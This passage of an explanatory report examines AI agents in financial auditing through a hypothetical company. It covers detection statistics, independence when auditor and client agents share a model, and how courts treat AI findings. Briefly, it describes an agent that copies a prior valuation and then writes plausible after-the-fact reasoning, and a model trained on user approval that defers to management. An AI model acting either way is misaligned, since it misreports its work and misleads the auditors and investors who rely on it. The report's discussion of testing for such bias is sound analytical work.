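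Aldermoor's auditor can use the agent's reasoning in the same way, as a list of statements to check. If the agent writes that it relied on 140 recent sales at an average of £90, the auditor can look up the sales. If they are real and support the valuation, the conclusion has a sound basis even if the model reached it some other way. Human auditors may also reach a conclusion by hunch and write down tidier reasons afterwards.

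The accuracy of the agent's stated reasoning matters more when a firm uses it to predict how the agent will perform next time. Suppose the agent copies last year's valuation and then writes a plausible argument from the sales figures. Its workpapers would look fine until sales collapsed. The firm could detect this by giving the agent altered sales figures and seeing whether its conclusion changes.

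### Testing every invoice

Suppose Aldermoor issued 50,000 sales invoices during the year and 100 of them are wrong. An agent compares every invoice with the order, the dispatch note and the payment. It flags 95% of the wrong invoices, but also 1% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct invoices | 499 | 49,401 | 49,900 |
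| Total | 594 | 49,406 | 50,000 |

Only 95 of the 594 flags, about one in six, are real errors. There are so many more correct invoices than wrong ones that even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about five times as many false flags as true ones. At ten minutes each, checking all 594 would take 99 hours, about two and a half weeks for one person. The auditor would also have to find out what caused the real errors and consider what the agent missed. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only about 145 flags to check.

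The agent still finds far more errors than a random sample of the same size would. A random sample of 594 invoices would contain about one wrong invoice on average, with a 30% chance of containing none. A sample of 60 would have only an 11% chance of containing any.

But auditors use samples mainly to judge whether the accounts could be materially wrong, which doesn't require finding every error. Aldermoor's revenue is £40 million, so its average invoice is £800. If all 100 wrong invoices were of average size and entirely false, they would overstate revenue by £80,000, which is below the £150,000 materiality threshold. A sample could support a clean opinion without containing any of the wrong invoices.

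A sample strong enough to do this alone would have to be large. Suppose the auditor selects invoices in proportion to their value and finds no errors. To be 95% confident that revenue is overstated by less than £150,000, the auditor would need a sample of about

3 ÷ (£150,000 ÷ £40,000,000) = 800

invoices, where 3 is the standard factor for 95% confidence with no errors. With 0.2% of revenue wrong, a sample this size would have about an 80% chance of including an error, and the auditor would then have to do more work. In practice, auditors test fewer invoices because they also have other evidence about revenue. Even so, investigating 594 flags is a reasonable amount of work by comparison.

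Another advantage of the sample is that an auditor who tests 60 invoices can ask customers to confirm them and trace payments to the bank. The agent only compares electronic records, most of which Aldermoor created. If an employee invented a sale and forged the order, dispatch note and payment record, the invoice could pass the agent's test, but a customer's reply would probably expose the fraud. The FRC warns that AI procedures covering a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional tests. It adds that comparing the two numerically may be impossible, so firms must use judgement and avoid overstating what the AI results show.

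Another weakness is that the firm has to estimate the 95% detection rate from earlier tests, as it would for the tool that selects sales contracts. If it planted 100 errors in test invoices and the agent found 95, the true rate could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. It could be lower still at Aldermoor if the company's errors differ from the planted ones. An agent that looks for unusual invoices might miss a pricing mistake that Aldermoor makes every month, because the mistake would look normal. The hypothetical firm in the FRC's retailer example runs fixed rules alongside its AI tool for a similar reason.

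Checking a few unflagged invoices would not confirm the agent's detection rate, because so few of them are wrong. The auditor would do better to use a small sample for work the agent cannot do, such as asking customers whether the sales took place. The sample would then add more reliable evidence about individual sales to the agent's broad coverage.

### When repeated runs disagree

AI outputs can vary between runs with the same instructions and records. Even the best agent in Huang and colleagues' tests passed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. Critics can argue that such an agent cannot provide reliable evidence, because an inspector who ran it again might get a different answer from the one in the file.

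A common reply is that human judgement varies too. Two experienced partners could reasonably put different values on Aldermoor's pump parts. ISA 230 requires that an outside auditor be able to understand the conclusion, but not that they would reach the same one.

The objection is right that one good run is weak evidence of how an agent usually performs. But that doesn't make a particular conclusion unsupported, because the records behind it remain the same however many times the agent runs. The reply is right that variation alone can't disqualify an AI system without disqualifying people as well. Showing that AI varies as little as people do would still require comparing both on the same workpapers.

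The reply also works better for questions on which reasonable people can disagree, such as what the pump parts will sell for, than for questions with a right answer, such as whether an invoice matches its dispatch note. If an agent answers the invoice question differently on different runs, at least one answer is wrong. Trainees make such mistakes too, but that does not excuse the error.

One advantage of an AI agent is that a firm can easily measure how much its answers vary. The firm can run the agent ten times in an evening, but could hardly ask ten partners to value the same parts. The FRC suggests having a model attempt a task several times, then having a person or another model choose the best output or combine them. If an agent is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its errors are independent, the majority of three runs will be right about 90% of the time.

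If the agent gets a task wrong every time, repeating the task does not help, because all the runs agree on the wrong answer. Settings that make its output more consistent do not help either. Using a different model may help, since it may have different weaknesses. Disagreement between runs can also be useful. If ten runs on the pump parts split six to four, the partner has a good reason to look at the valuation personally.

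## Independence when the auditor is an AI system

An auditor must also be independent of the company it audits. The rules mostly restrict the interests and relationships of people and firms, and an AI agent has no shares, career or relatives, so it would satisfy nearly all of them. However, the firm that operates it, the supplier that built it, its training, or a model it shares with the company's own systems could still distort its work.

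Existing independence rules cover the audit firm well, suppliers only in part, and shared models hardly at all. No rule clearly prohibits Aldermoor's bookkeeping agent from running on the same model as its auditor's agent. But if they share a model, the auditor's agent may miss many of the bookkeeping agent's errors.

### Independence of mind and in appearance

The IESBA's code, which ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reproduces, defines two kinds of independence. Independence of mind is a state of mind that lets an auditor reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

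US law has both ideas in one sentence. Under Rule 2-01, reproduced in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accountant must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the audit. The accountant also fails the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude otherwise. In applying it, the SEC (2021) first considers whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

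- gives the auditor and the company a shared or conflicting interest
- puts the auditor in the position of auditing their own work
- makes the auditor act as the company's manager or employee
- makes the auditor an advocate for the company.

The FRC's *State of play* (2024) recommends judging an auditor's independence from the perspective of an informed investor, shareholder or other public interest stakeholder. In the UK, this third party must not be another auditor. The appearance of independence matters because investors who doubt an auditor's independence have less confidence in the audit, as the SEC explained when it amended its auditor independence rule in 2020.

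The detailed rules mostly restrict relationships between auditors and the companies they audit. In the US, members of the audit team and their immediate families may not own shares in the audited company. With a few exceptions, a firm also loses its independence if a member of its audit team takes a senior financial reporting role at a listed client within about a year of working on that client's audit. Regulators restrict these relationships because they cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, and because auditors may not notice their own bias.

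### What could bias an AI agent

The firm that operates the agent is the most obvious source of bias. Aldermoor pays the firm a fee, and the firm decides how readily the agent flags an invoice, so the agent's settings can reflect the firm's interest even though the agent has no interest in the fee. In the earlier example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% reduced flags from 594 to about 145. A firm on a fixed fee saves more than 70 hours by making that change, even if the agent then misses more real errors.

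The supplier may have an interest in what the audit finds. Suppose one company sells Aldermoor a bookkeeping agent and sells the auditor the agent that checks the books. Every error the auditor's agent finds is bad publicity for the supplier's other product. Even without acting dishonestly, the supplier could put less effort into detecting the errors that its bookkeeping agent tends to make.

The effect of training on independence is harder to assess. If a developer rewarded a model for answers that users liked, an agent built on it might accept the finance director's valuations too readily. Nobody would have intended to favour Aldermoor, and the same tendency would favour the management of every company the firm audits.

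A firm can test an agent for bias directly. It could give the agent the evidence on the obsolete pump parts twice, once with the finance director's valuation and once without. If the agent's own valuation consistently moves towards the director's figure although the director has offered no new evidence, something other than the evidence is influencing it. The firm could also change the name of the bookkeeping software in the files and see whether the agent finds fewer errors. These tests detect only the influences the firm thinks to look for.

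The partner's independence of mind is also at risk. According to New Zealand's XRB, the code now lists over-reliance on technology as a bias that can impair objectivity. A partner with no ties to Aldermoor could therefore fail to be objective by accepting whatever the agent concludes.

### Three questions and four grades

Professional codes treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading it from 0 to 3 on three separate questions. They designed the scale mainly for audits of AI agents but also apply it to agents that audit a company's processes.

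| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it share with the system it checks? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family and version, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or supplier that keeps the logs |
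| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | A supplier that invents records before anyone signs them |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI component, and it gets the data by a separate route | Only someone who defeats the technology that proves which program made the record |

The higher evidence grades depend on cryptography. At grade 2, software signs each record and an outside witness keeps a digital fingerprint of the log, so any later change is detectable. Grade 3 adds proof of which program created the record, for instance from secure hardware, but does not prove that the program worked correctly.

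The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this the weakest-link rule and justify it by imagining someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion. This person needs only an auditor they control, a blind spot that both systems share, or evidence they can alter, and high grades on the other two questions would not stop them. A regulator's own auditor would get grade 0 if it ran the company's model and relied on the company agent's account of itself.

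Suppose Aldermoor's bookkeeping agent and its auditor's agent run on the same model, and the supplier keeps ordinary logs. Control gets grade 2 because the auditor is a separate firm that Aldermoor pays. Shared components get 0 because of the common model, and evidence gets 1 because of the ordinary logs, so the overall grade is 0. Nearly every conventional company audit would also get at most grade 2 on control, since the company pays for it. Existing independence rules mostly cover control and provide little guidance on shared components or evidence.

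The evidence grades measure only whether someone could have altered a record, and an authentic record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification software that had to exclude 82 web addresses because its readings of them might be partial. In 74 of these cases, the file was exactly as long as the program's download limit. An export of Aldermoor's invoices that stopped at 10,000 of 50,000 could also carry a valid signature. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

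### When both agents use the same model

Suppose Aldermoor's bookkeeping agent processes 1,000 supplier invoices with confusing terms and gets 100 wrong. The auditor's agent checks them all and also misreads 10% of such invoices on average. If the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, the auditor's agent would miss about 10 of the 100 errors. It would miss more if both agents tended to misread the same invoices.

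Let *p* be the chance that each agent gets an invoice wrong and *r* the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both get it wrong is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

When *r* is 0, this is p², as for two unrelated coin tosses. When *r* is 1, it is *p*, and the second agent adds nothing. With *p* at 0.10 and *r* at 0.44, the result is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%, so the auditor's agent would miss about 50 of the 100 errors.

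The figure of 0.44 comes from earlier research in which nine AI judges together provided only about two independent opinions. The formula for the effective number of opinions from *n* judges is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3.

Those nine judges came from seven different model families, so 0.44 is closer to the case where Aldermoor and its auditor use different models. Two agents on the same model would probably be more alike. For that case, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of an agent's misses have a cause that also affects the other agent.

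| Relation between the two agents | Chance that both get an invoice wrong | Errors the auditor's agent finds, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes unrelated | 1% | 90 |
| Correlation of 0.44 | about 5% | about 50 |
| 90% of misses have a shared cause (assumed) | about 9% | about 10 |

Only the correlation of 0.44 is based on measurement, and the judges in that research were scoring AI-generated text, not auditing. The table shows how much correlation matters, but it does not predict what would happen at Aldermoor.

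Correlation also affects the audit risk formula, which multiplies the chance that the company's own checks miss an error by the chance that the auditor misses it too. This works only if the second figure applies to the errors that got past the company. An auditor who measures an agent's miss rate on ordinary test invoices gets a different figure, because those include errors that Aldermoor's agent would have caught. When the two miss rates differ, the chance that both miss is

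p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For Aldermoor's inventory, the company's checks missed an error 50% of the time and the auditor could miss 12.5%. With an inherent risk of 80%, the audit risk was 5% if their misses were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses would raise it to about 9%, even if both agents remained as accurate as before.

Copies of the agent could fail on the same invoices because of a shared cause that affects every copy, in which case running more copies would not help. They could also do so because some invoices are harder than others, and then more copies would help. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that the two explanations give the same result for two reviewers but different results for nine. All nine miss an error about 4.6% of the time under the first explanation and about 0.9% under the second. An audit firm would need to test at least three agents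 together to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Whether a shared model breaches the rules

People's mistakes are correlated too. Aldermoor's finance director and the engagement partner may have passed the same exams and learned the same habits at the same firm, but nobody concludes that the partner cannot audit the company. In a well-known software experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, separate teams independently wrote 27 programs to one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

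This is a good reply to anyone who demands that two agents have nothing in common, but a shared model can still do harm. The partner and the finance director have learned from different clients, colleagues and mistakes, whereas two agents on one model may differ only in their instructions and tools. A dishonest employee could also test forged invoices on Aldermoor's own agent until one passed, and then expect the auditor's agent, which runs on the same model, to accept it too. It would be much harder to test a series of forgeries on a partner in advance.

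Still, a shared model probably does not breach current independence rules. It gives the auditor no financial interest in Aldermoor and no relationship with its directors. The auditor is also not checking its own work, unless the audit firm built the bookkeeping agent. The SEC's general standard is about objectivity, and an agent can be impartial and still misread an invoice, although one could argue that a reasonable investor would doubt an auditor whose agent has the same blind spots as the company's.

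The problem of two agents running on the same model fits better under the rules on evidence than under the rules on independence. The agents are hardly separate sources, so an auditor who counts their agreement as independent confirmation overstates the evidence, even if the firm has complied with every independence rule.

The auditor first has to know which model the company uses. Bacudo reports that the AICPA's practice aid advises auditors to determine early how far the company relies on AI in its financial reporting. Many companies may still rely on it very little. Umesh (2026), in *FRC study finds cautious, uneven use of AI in UK corporate reporting*, describes use that is rising but inconsistent. If a supplier will not disclose its model, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for shared components at 1, because "unknown is not independent". This cap is strict on firms that buy their tools,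 but it gives suppliers a reason to disclose.

For the most important tests, the auditor could use another AI supplier's model. Matching invoices to orders and dispatch notes may not need a model, since ordinary software can compare the amounts by fixed rules. An auditor can also read the contracts that the bookkeeping agent found confusing, or ask Aldermoor's suppliers what they are owed. Asking the suppliers is especially valuable because their answers do not depend on either agent reading Aldermoor's documents correctly.

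Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that, for most types of error, an outside firm whose agent shares the client's model finds and reports 8.9% of the errors that the client's agent missed. If the firm's agent uses a different supplier's model, the estimate rises to 45.8%. They calculated both figures from values they chose, including a 90% chance that the firm reports what it finds, and did not measure either one. The figures also exclude anything the human team would find by itself, such as a discrepancy at the stock count.

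The same calculations show a weakness in the weakest-link rule. An internal team with a very different system and excellent evidence gets an overall grade of 1, yet finds more errors (51.6%) than an outside firm with grade 2 on all three questions (45.8%). So a regulator that required a minimum overall grade could reject the more effective audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this and want auditors to publish all three grades. Averaging them would be worse, because a high grade on one question would hide a 0 on another.

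### Business ties with AI suppliers

An audit firm can depend on an AI supplier in ways it never depended on a spreadsheet maker. This dependence matters most when the firm also audits the supplier.

The SEC's Rule 2-01 bars an audit firm from having direct or material indirect business relationships with a company it audits. It makes an exception for a firm that buys from the company as an ordinary consumer. If the company supplies AI models, a firm that pays the standard price for one would probably qualify, but a firm that develops an accounting agent with the company and shares the revenue probably would not.

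Such deals raise two concerns that the IESBA associates with new technology businesses. The firm faces a self-interest threat if its income depends on the product's success, and an advocacy threat if it promotes the product to customers while auditing the supplier's accounts.

The ordinary-consumer exception makes sense for office furniture, because a firm that has a dispute with one seller can buy from another. It is less convincing for a model used in every audit the firm performs. If replacing the model would mean retesting hundreds of agents, the firm might hesitate to reject the supplier's accounts, even if the two had no joint venture. Nothing suggests that this has happened. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring firms to show that they could switch suppliers within a reasonable time.

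The independence rules offer less protection when the supplier of the AI agent is not an audit client. Aldermoor's auditor must be independent of Aldermoor, but the company that built the auditor's agent need not be. That company could own shares in Aldermoor or have Aldermoor as one of its largest customers. The closest thing to a safeguard in the UK is the FRC's eligibility condition on outside influence, which may cover engineers who decide how an agent tests inventory.

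The IESBA's *Technology Working Group Phase 2 Report* concluded that, with few exceptions, the board's code remained relevant to new technology. But its fact-finding ended in 2022, before the large firms put AI agents into their audits, so the report is weak evidence that the code can deal with these agents.

### Selling insights to the company

An agent that reads every invoice will find information about Aldermoor that its managers would like to have, at little extra cost to the audit firm. The firm may be tempted to use this information to win other work. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the FRC has warned firms not to overhype their AI to sell additional services.

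The warning accompanies guidance that the FRC published on 16 November 2026. The guidance covers auditors who pass on insights from technology, including AI, and auditors who give a company access to the technology to obtain insights directly (FRC, *Ethical Guidance*). *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) explains that the guidance adds no new requirements and does not ban any use of AI. The FRC wrote it because auditors had asked how to apply the existing Ethical Standard.

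The guidance describes four threats: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity. The risk is greater when the work behind an insight is not part of the audit, as Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, also reports. Four insights from Aldermoor's audit show how this might work:

- The agent finds that staff can change suppliers' bank details without approval. If this is a significant weakness in Aldermoor's controls, auditing standards require the auditor to report it to the directors, so doing so poses no threat to independence.
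- While testing receivables, the agent notices that customers in one region pay three weeks late. This comes from work that supports the opinion, and the firm may not need a formal review before mentioning it.
- The agent calculates that Aldermoor could save money with a different delivery company. Regular advice on such unrelated topics could make the auditor look too close to management. If the firm used technology that Aldermoor lacks, it might also look like a demonstration, or in the FRC's words a "basis for winning future work".
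- The firm lets Aldermoor use its warranty-forecasting agent, and the directors put the forecast in the accounts. The auditor would then be checking a figure that its own agent had produced, which is a self-review threat.

Accounting Today's *New technology means new ethical dilemmas for accountants* quotes a regulator's concern about "scope creep", in which a firm gives a company slightly more detailed insights each year until it has taken on management's responsibilities without realising it. IESBA and APESB's *Practical Guidance for Auditors in Technology-Related Scenarios* (2023) makes clear that a firm must not take on those responsibilities for any audit client. An agent that sends its findings to Aldermoor automatically could make scope creep worse, because nobody at the firm would decide whether each finding belonged in an audit.

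## AI audit findings as evidence in court

An AI agent's audit findings can later become evidence in a lawsuit, where a judge applies different tests to them. Courts in the US and in England and Wales can admit such findings, but the findings carry most weight when a person can explain why they are reliable. US rules have a gap when no expert testifies. English courts presume that computers work properly, and that presumption helped convict hundreds of innocent people in the Post Office Horizon cases.

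### From the audit file to the courtroom

Suppose an American company buys Aldermoor. In the next audit, the AI agent compares the sales ledger with the warehouse's shipping log and reports that Aldermoor recorded 40 sales too early. The goods left just after the year end, but Aldermoor included the £600,000 of revenue in that year's accounts, which the buyer had relied on. At a profit margin of 30%, the error overstated profit by £180,000. The buyer sues the former owners, who had guaranteed the accounts were right.

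An auditor decides what to use as evidence and how much weight to give it, but in court the other side can object to each item and a judge may exclude it. But the buyer has to show only that its case is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than reasonable assurance. A finding too weak to support an audit opinion could therefore be enough to win a lawsuit, if the judge admits it.

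The agent's report contains three claims:

1. The 40 shipments left after the year end.
2. Aldermoor did not record other sales too late, which would have offset the error.
3. The accounts overstated profit by £180,000.

The buyer can prove the first claim without the agent, because 40 invoices and 40 shipping records are few enough for a person to check. The second claim depends on the agent's search through thousands of invoices, which nobody can check the same way, so the rules on AI evidence matter most for claims like this one.

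### Authentication and hearsay in the US

In a US federal court, the buyer must first authenticate the report, which means showing that it is what the buyer says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. The buyer can do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results.

Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, discusses *United States v. Gafford* in a memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). In that case, a woman put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope to find out where her missing mail went. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it by mailing one to her brother, and the appeals court accepted this. By that standard, an audit manager who had watched an AI agent find errors planted to test it could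 probably authenticate its report.

Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a system's output in writing instead of testifying, but a vague certificate may fail. In *United States v. Gogic*, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted phone network. Their certificate stated only in general terms that European police had collected the data, and the judge wanted to know more about how the spreadsheets were produced. Capra thinks the judge may have treated a doubt about reliability as a question of authentication. The wording of Rule 901 makes this confusion more likely, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines what would happen if rulemakers repealed the part about accurate results.

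The former owners might also allege that someone forged the shipping records with AI. Under a draft Rule 901(c), they would need evidence of forgery, and the buyer would then have to show that the records were more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had seen a party challenge an image or recording as a deepfake. That figure leaves out forged business documents, which are a bigger worry for auditors.

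The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it states. US courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. If a warehouse clerk typed the dates into Aldermoor's shipping log, the log is hearsay, but the exception for business records should cover it because staff enter the dates routinely and at the time of each shipment.

The agent's report probably needs no hearsay exception, because under the federal rules only a person can make a statement. If the hearsay rule did apply, a report from a routine audit would be more likely to qualify as a business record than one the buyer ordered for the lawsuit, because courts distrust records that a party creates for trial.

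Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, wants to extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that no current rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under his change, judges could use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The buyer could not have a technician simply repeat the agent's conclusion unless an exception applied.

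### Reliability when an expert testifies

The buyer could instead call a forensic accountant who relied on the agent. Rule 702 then requires the buyer to show that the accountant's opinion will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and reflects reliable methods applied reliably to the case.

Courts have rejected experts who could not defend their AI tools. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York state case that Capra's memo also covers, an expert had checked a damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot. The expert could not remember the prompt or identify Copilot's sources. When the court asked Copilot the same question several times, it got a different figure each time.

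An expert may also have to justify a tool's method, as well as understand how it works. The expert in *Jackson v. Nuvasive* understood how one patent-rating tool calculated its scores, but gave its factors equal weight without explaining why. One factor was the number of inventors, which the judge considered a dubious sign of a patent's value. The accountant in the Aldermoor case would have to explain why the agent's method suits these sales. If a contract made the customer the owner of a pump before it left the warehouse, for example, the shipping date might be the wrong date to use.

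Rule 702 does not clearly apply if the buyer calls only the technician who ran the agent. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the advisory committee, describes this gap in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The worry is that a party could avoid the reliability test by not calling an expert witness.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. That version required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

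It would probably have covered the agent's claim that no late sales offset the early ones. The law firm Steptoe's commentary *AI in the Courtroom* gives a similar example, in which the defence in a fraud trial offers an AI forensic accounting report.

The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, pointed out that, read literally, it covers a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

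The foundation also feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth has the stronger argument, because the rule would add a test where there may be none. But a rule that describes how to offer evidence without an expert could still lead more parties to do so.

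A witness at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' January 2026 hearing also disputed the test itself, wanting standards written for machines rather than borrowed from the vocabulary of human experts. Capra answers that it makes no sense to apply one standard to an AI tool when an expert testifies about it and another when nobody does.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence". The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof instead, such as convincing validation tests. Judges would also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result,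 judges should usually exclude the evidence, although an expert can justify admitting it by showing that the system has a low error rate.

Rule 707 is not in force, and the committee has not published the redraft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee decided to consult technology experts in the autumn, and Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. The committee does not seem to have decided since then whether to publish or drop the rule, though Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

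### The presumption that computers work properly

If the buyer sued in London, hearsay would be a smaller obstacle, because English civil courts admit it and decide how much weight to give it. The court would also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party that relied on a computer record in a criminal court to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that this test was hard to meet and missed the main causes of error. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, which left the general presumption in place.

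Unreliable computer evidence contributed to wrongful convictions in the UK Post Office scandal. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, recorded shortfalls at local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people, many of them subpostmasters who ran those branches, of offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had often done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

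The presumption required subpostmasters to raise doubts about Horizon, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error records. The Court of Appeal's decision rested mainly on the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose those errors. Repealing the presumption might therefore have achieved little without better disclosure, since a Fujitsu employee could have certified that the system worked.

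Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice consulted on computer evidence in criminal cases between January and April 2025, but no new rule appears to be in force. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported delays in reviewing about 100 benefit fraud prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions had brought with the Post Office's support.

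The presumption is poorly suited to AI agents, even in a civil case like Aldermoor's. Unlike a working calculator, a language model can run exactly as its developer intended and still give a wrong answer, for example by misreading a contract. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested made many errors without any sign that a computer had malfunctioned. Presuming that the agent ran properly would therefore do little to help the court decide whether Aldermoor recorded 40 sales early.

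### The personal duties of an expert witness

In English civil cases, Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules defines an expert as a person instructed to give or prepare expert evidence for the court. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to whoever pays the fee. Experts must give an objective opinion, consider facts that count against it, admit when a question is outside their expertise, and tell the parties if that opinion changes.

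Expert witnesses must also state who carried out any test they used and whether they supervised it. An accountant who relied on Aldermoor's agent should therefore say so, rather than present the agent's search as their own work.

Finally, the expert signs a statement of truth. Anyone who makes a false statement in it without an honest belief in its truth risks proceedings for contempt of court, which can end in prison. Since 2011, clients have been able to sue their own experts for negligence. In the US, an expert testifies under oath and can be prosecuted for perjury.

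An agent could write a balanced report and include all the required declarations, but it could not take on the duties behind them, because it is not a person whom a court can instruct, question under oath or punish. The declarations would bind nobody until a human adopted them.

An expert witness's duties do not guarantee good evidence. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the Post Office without disclosing bugs he knew about. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that this breached those duties, and the engineer later told a public inquiry that nobody had explained them to him.

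### Whether software must face cross-examination

The former owners could argue that the agent's finding is worthless because they cannot cross-examine software. Cross-examination lets lawyers test whether a witness saw clearly, remembers correctly, is honest and is understood correctly by the jury. Lawyers could type questions into the agent, but its answers would be new output. The court in *Weber* asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. Its output recommended having experts verify them, which was sensible but gave no information about the disputed figures.

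Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017), in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that a court relying on a machine's claim trusts the machine much as it would trust a witness. The machine can mislead the court because of poor design, bad data, careless operation or ambiguous output. But Roth argues that courts should test machines with methods suited to them, such as examining the software before trial and comparing its earlier outputs.

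At Aldermoor, the former owners could start with the agent's logs, which might show that the agent used a shipping record's reprint date instead of the date the goods left. Cross-examining the engagement partner would probably not reveal this, because the partner may never have opened the record.

A party disputing the finding could also have its own expert rerun the agent, which is impossible with a human witness's original judgement. If the expert changed a shipping date and the agent still concluded that the sale was recorded too early, its conclusion could not depend on that date. The expert can run this test only while the supplier still offers the model.

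Validation studies measure how often the agent is right. Suppose nine in ten of its flags were correct in tests on similar companies. About 36 of the 40 sales would then have been recorded too early, and profit would be overstated by about £162,000 instead of £180,000. Someone could identify the four mistakes by reading the shipping records, but not from the study.

These methods do not fully replace cross-examination, in which a lawyer can ask a human expert to consider a new explanation and watch the expert struggle with it. Jurors may also trust a computer too much, so the notes to the redrafted Rule 707 suggest warning them that AI output can be wrong.

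Such findings may still have value as evidence despite this objection. Judge Richard Sullivan, a member of the advisory committee, observed that a system may be reliable even if no witness can explain how it learns (Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*). The objection is strongest when the supplier also refuses to disclose logs, test results or the model, because the former owners then have no good way to challenge the agent's findings, much the same problem that subpostmasters faced with Horizon.

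### When an expert adopts a finding

A human expert who adopts the agent's finding gives the other side someone to cross-examine. This helps only if the expert has a basis for the opinion beyond the agent's output.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), where an expert testified about drug tests using the notes of an analyst who was not in court. The Court held that if an expert presents an absent analyst's statements as the basis for an opinion, and those statements support the opinion only if they are true, the prosecution is offering them for their truth. The case concerns a criminal defendant's right to confront human witnesses, so it would not decide the Aldermoor lawsuit. But if an accountant merely repeats what the agent found, the former owners are in much the same position as that defendant, who could not question the analyst.

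A good test is to remove the agent's conclusion from the accountant's report and see what is left.

| The agent's claim | The accountant adopts it by | The accountant only relays it by |
|---|---|---|
| 40 shipments left after the year end | Reading the shipping records and the delivery terms | Copying the agent's list |
| No late sales offset the error | Explaining how well the agent finds late sales, and checking the largest sales recorded early in the new year | Stating that the agent checked every invoice |
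| Profit was £180,000 too high | Recalculating the margin on the 40 sales | Repeating the total |

The accountant can testify to the claim about late sales without redoing the agent's whole search, provided they have good grounds for trusting the method, including its known error rate, and can defend those grounds under questioning. If the audit firm will not disclose how it tested the agent, the accountant can still testify about the 40 sales but should not vouch for the thousands of invoices that only the agent examined.

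## Liability when an AI-performed audit is wrong

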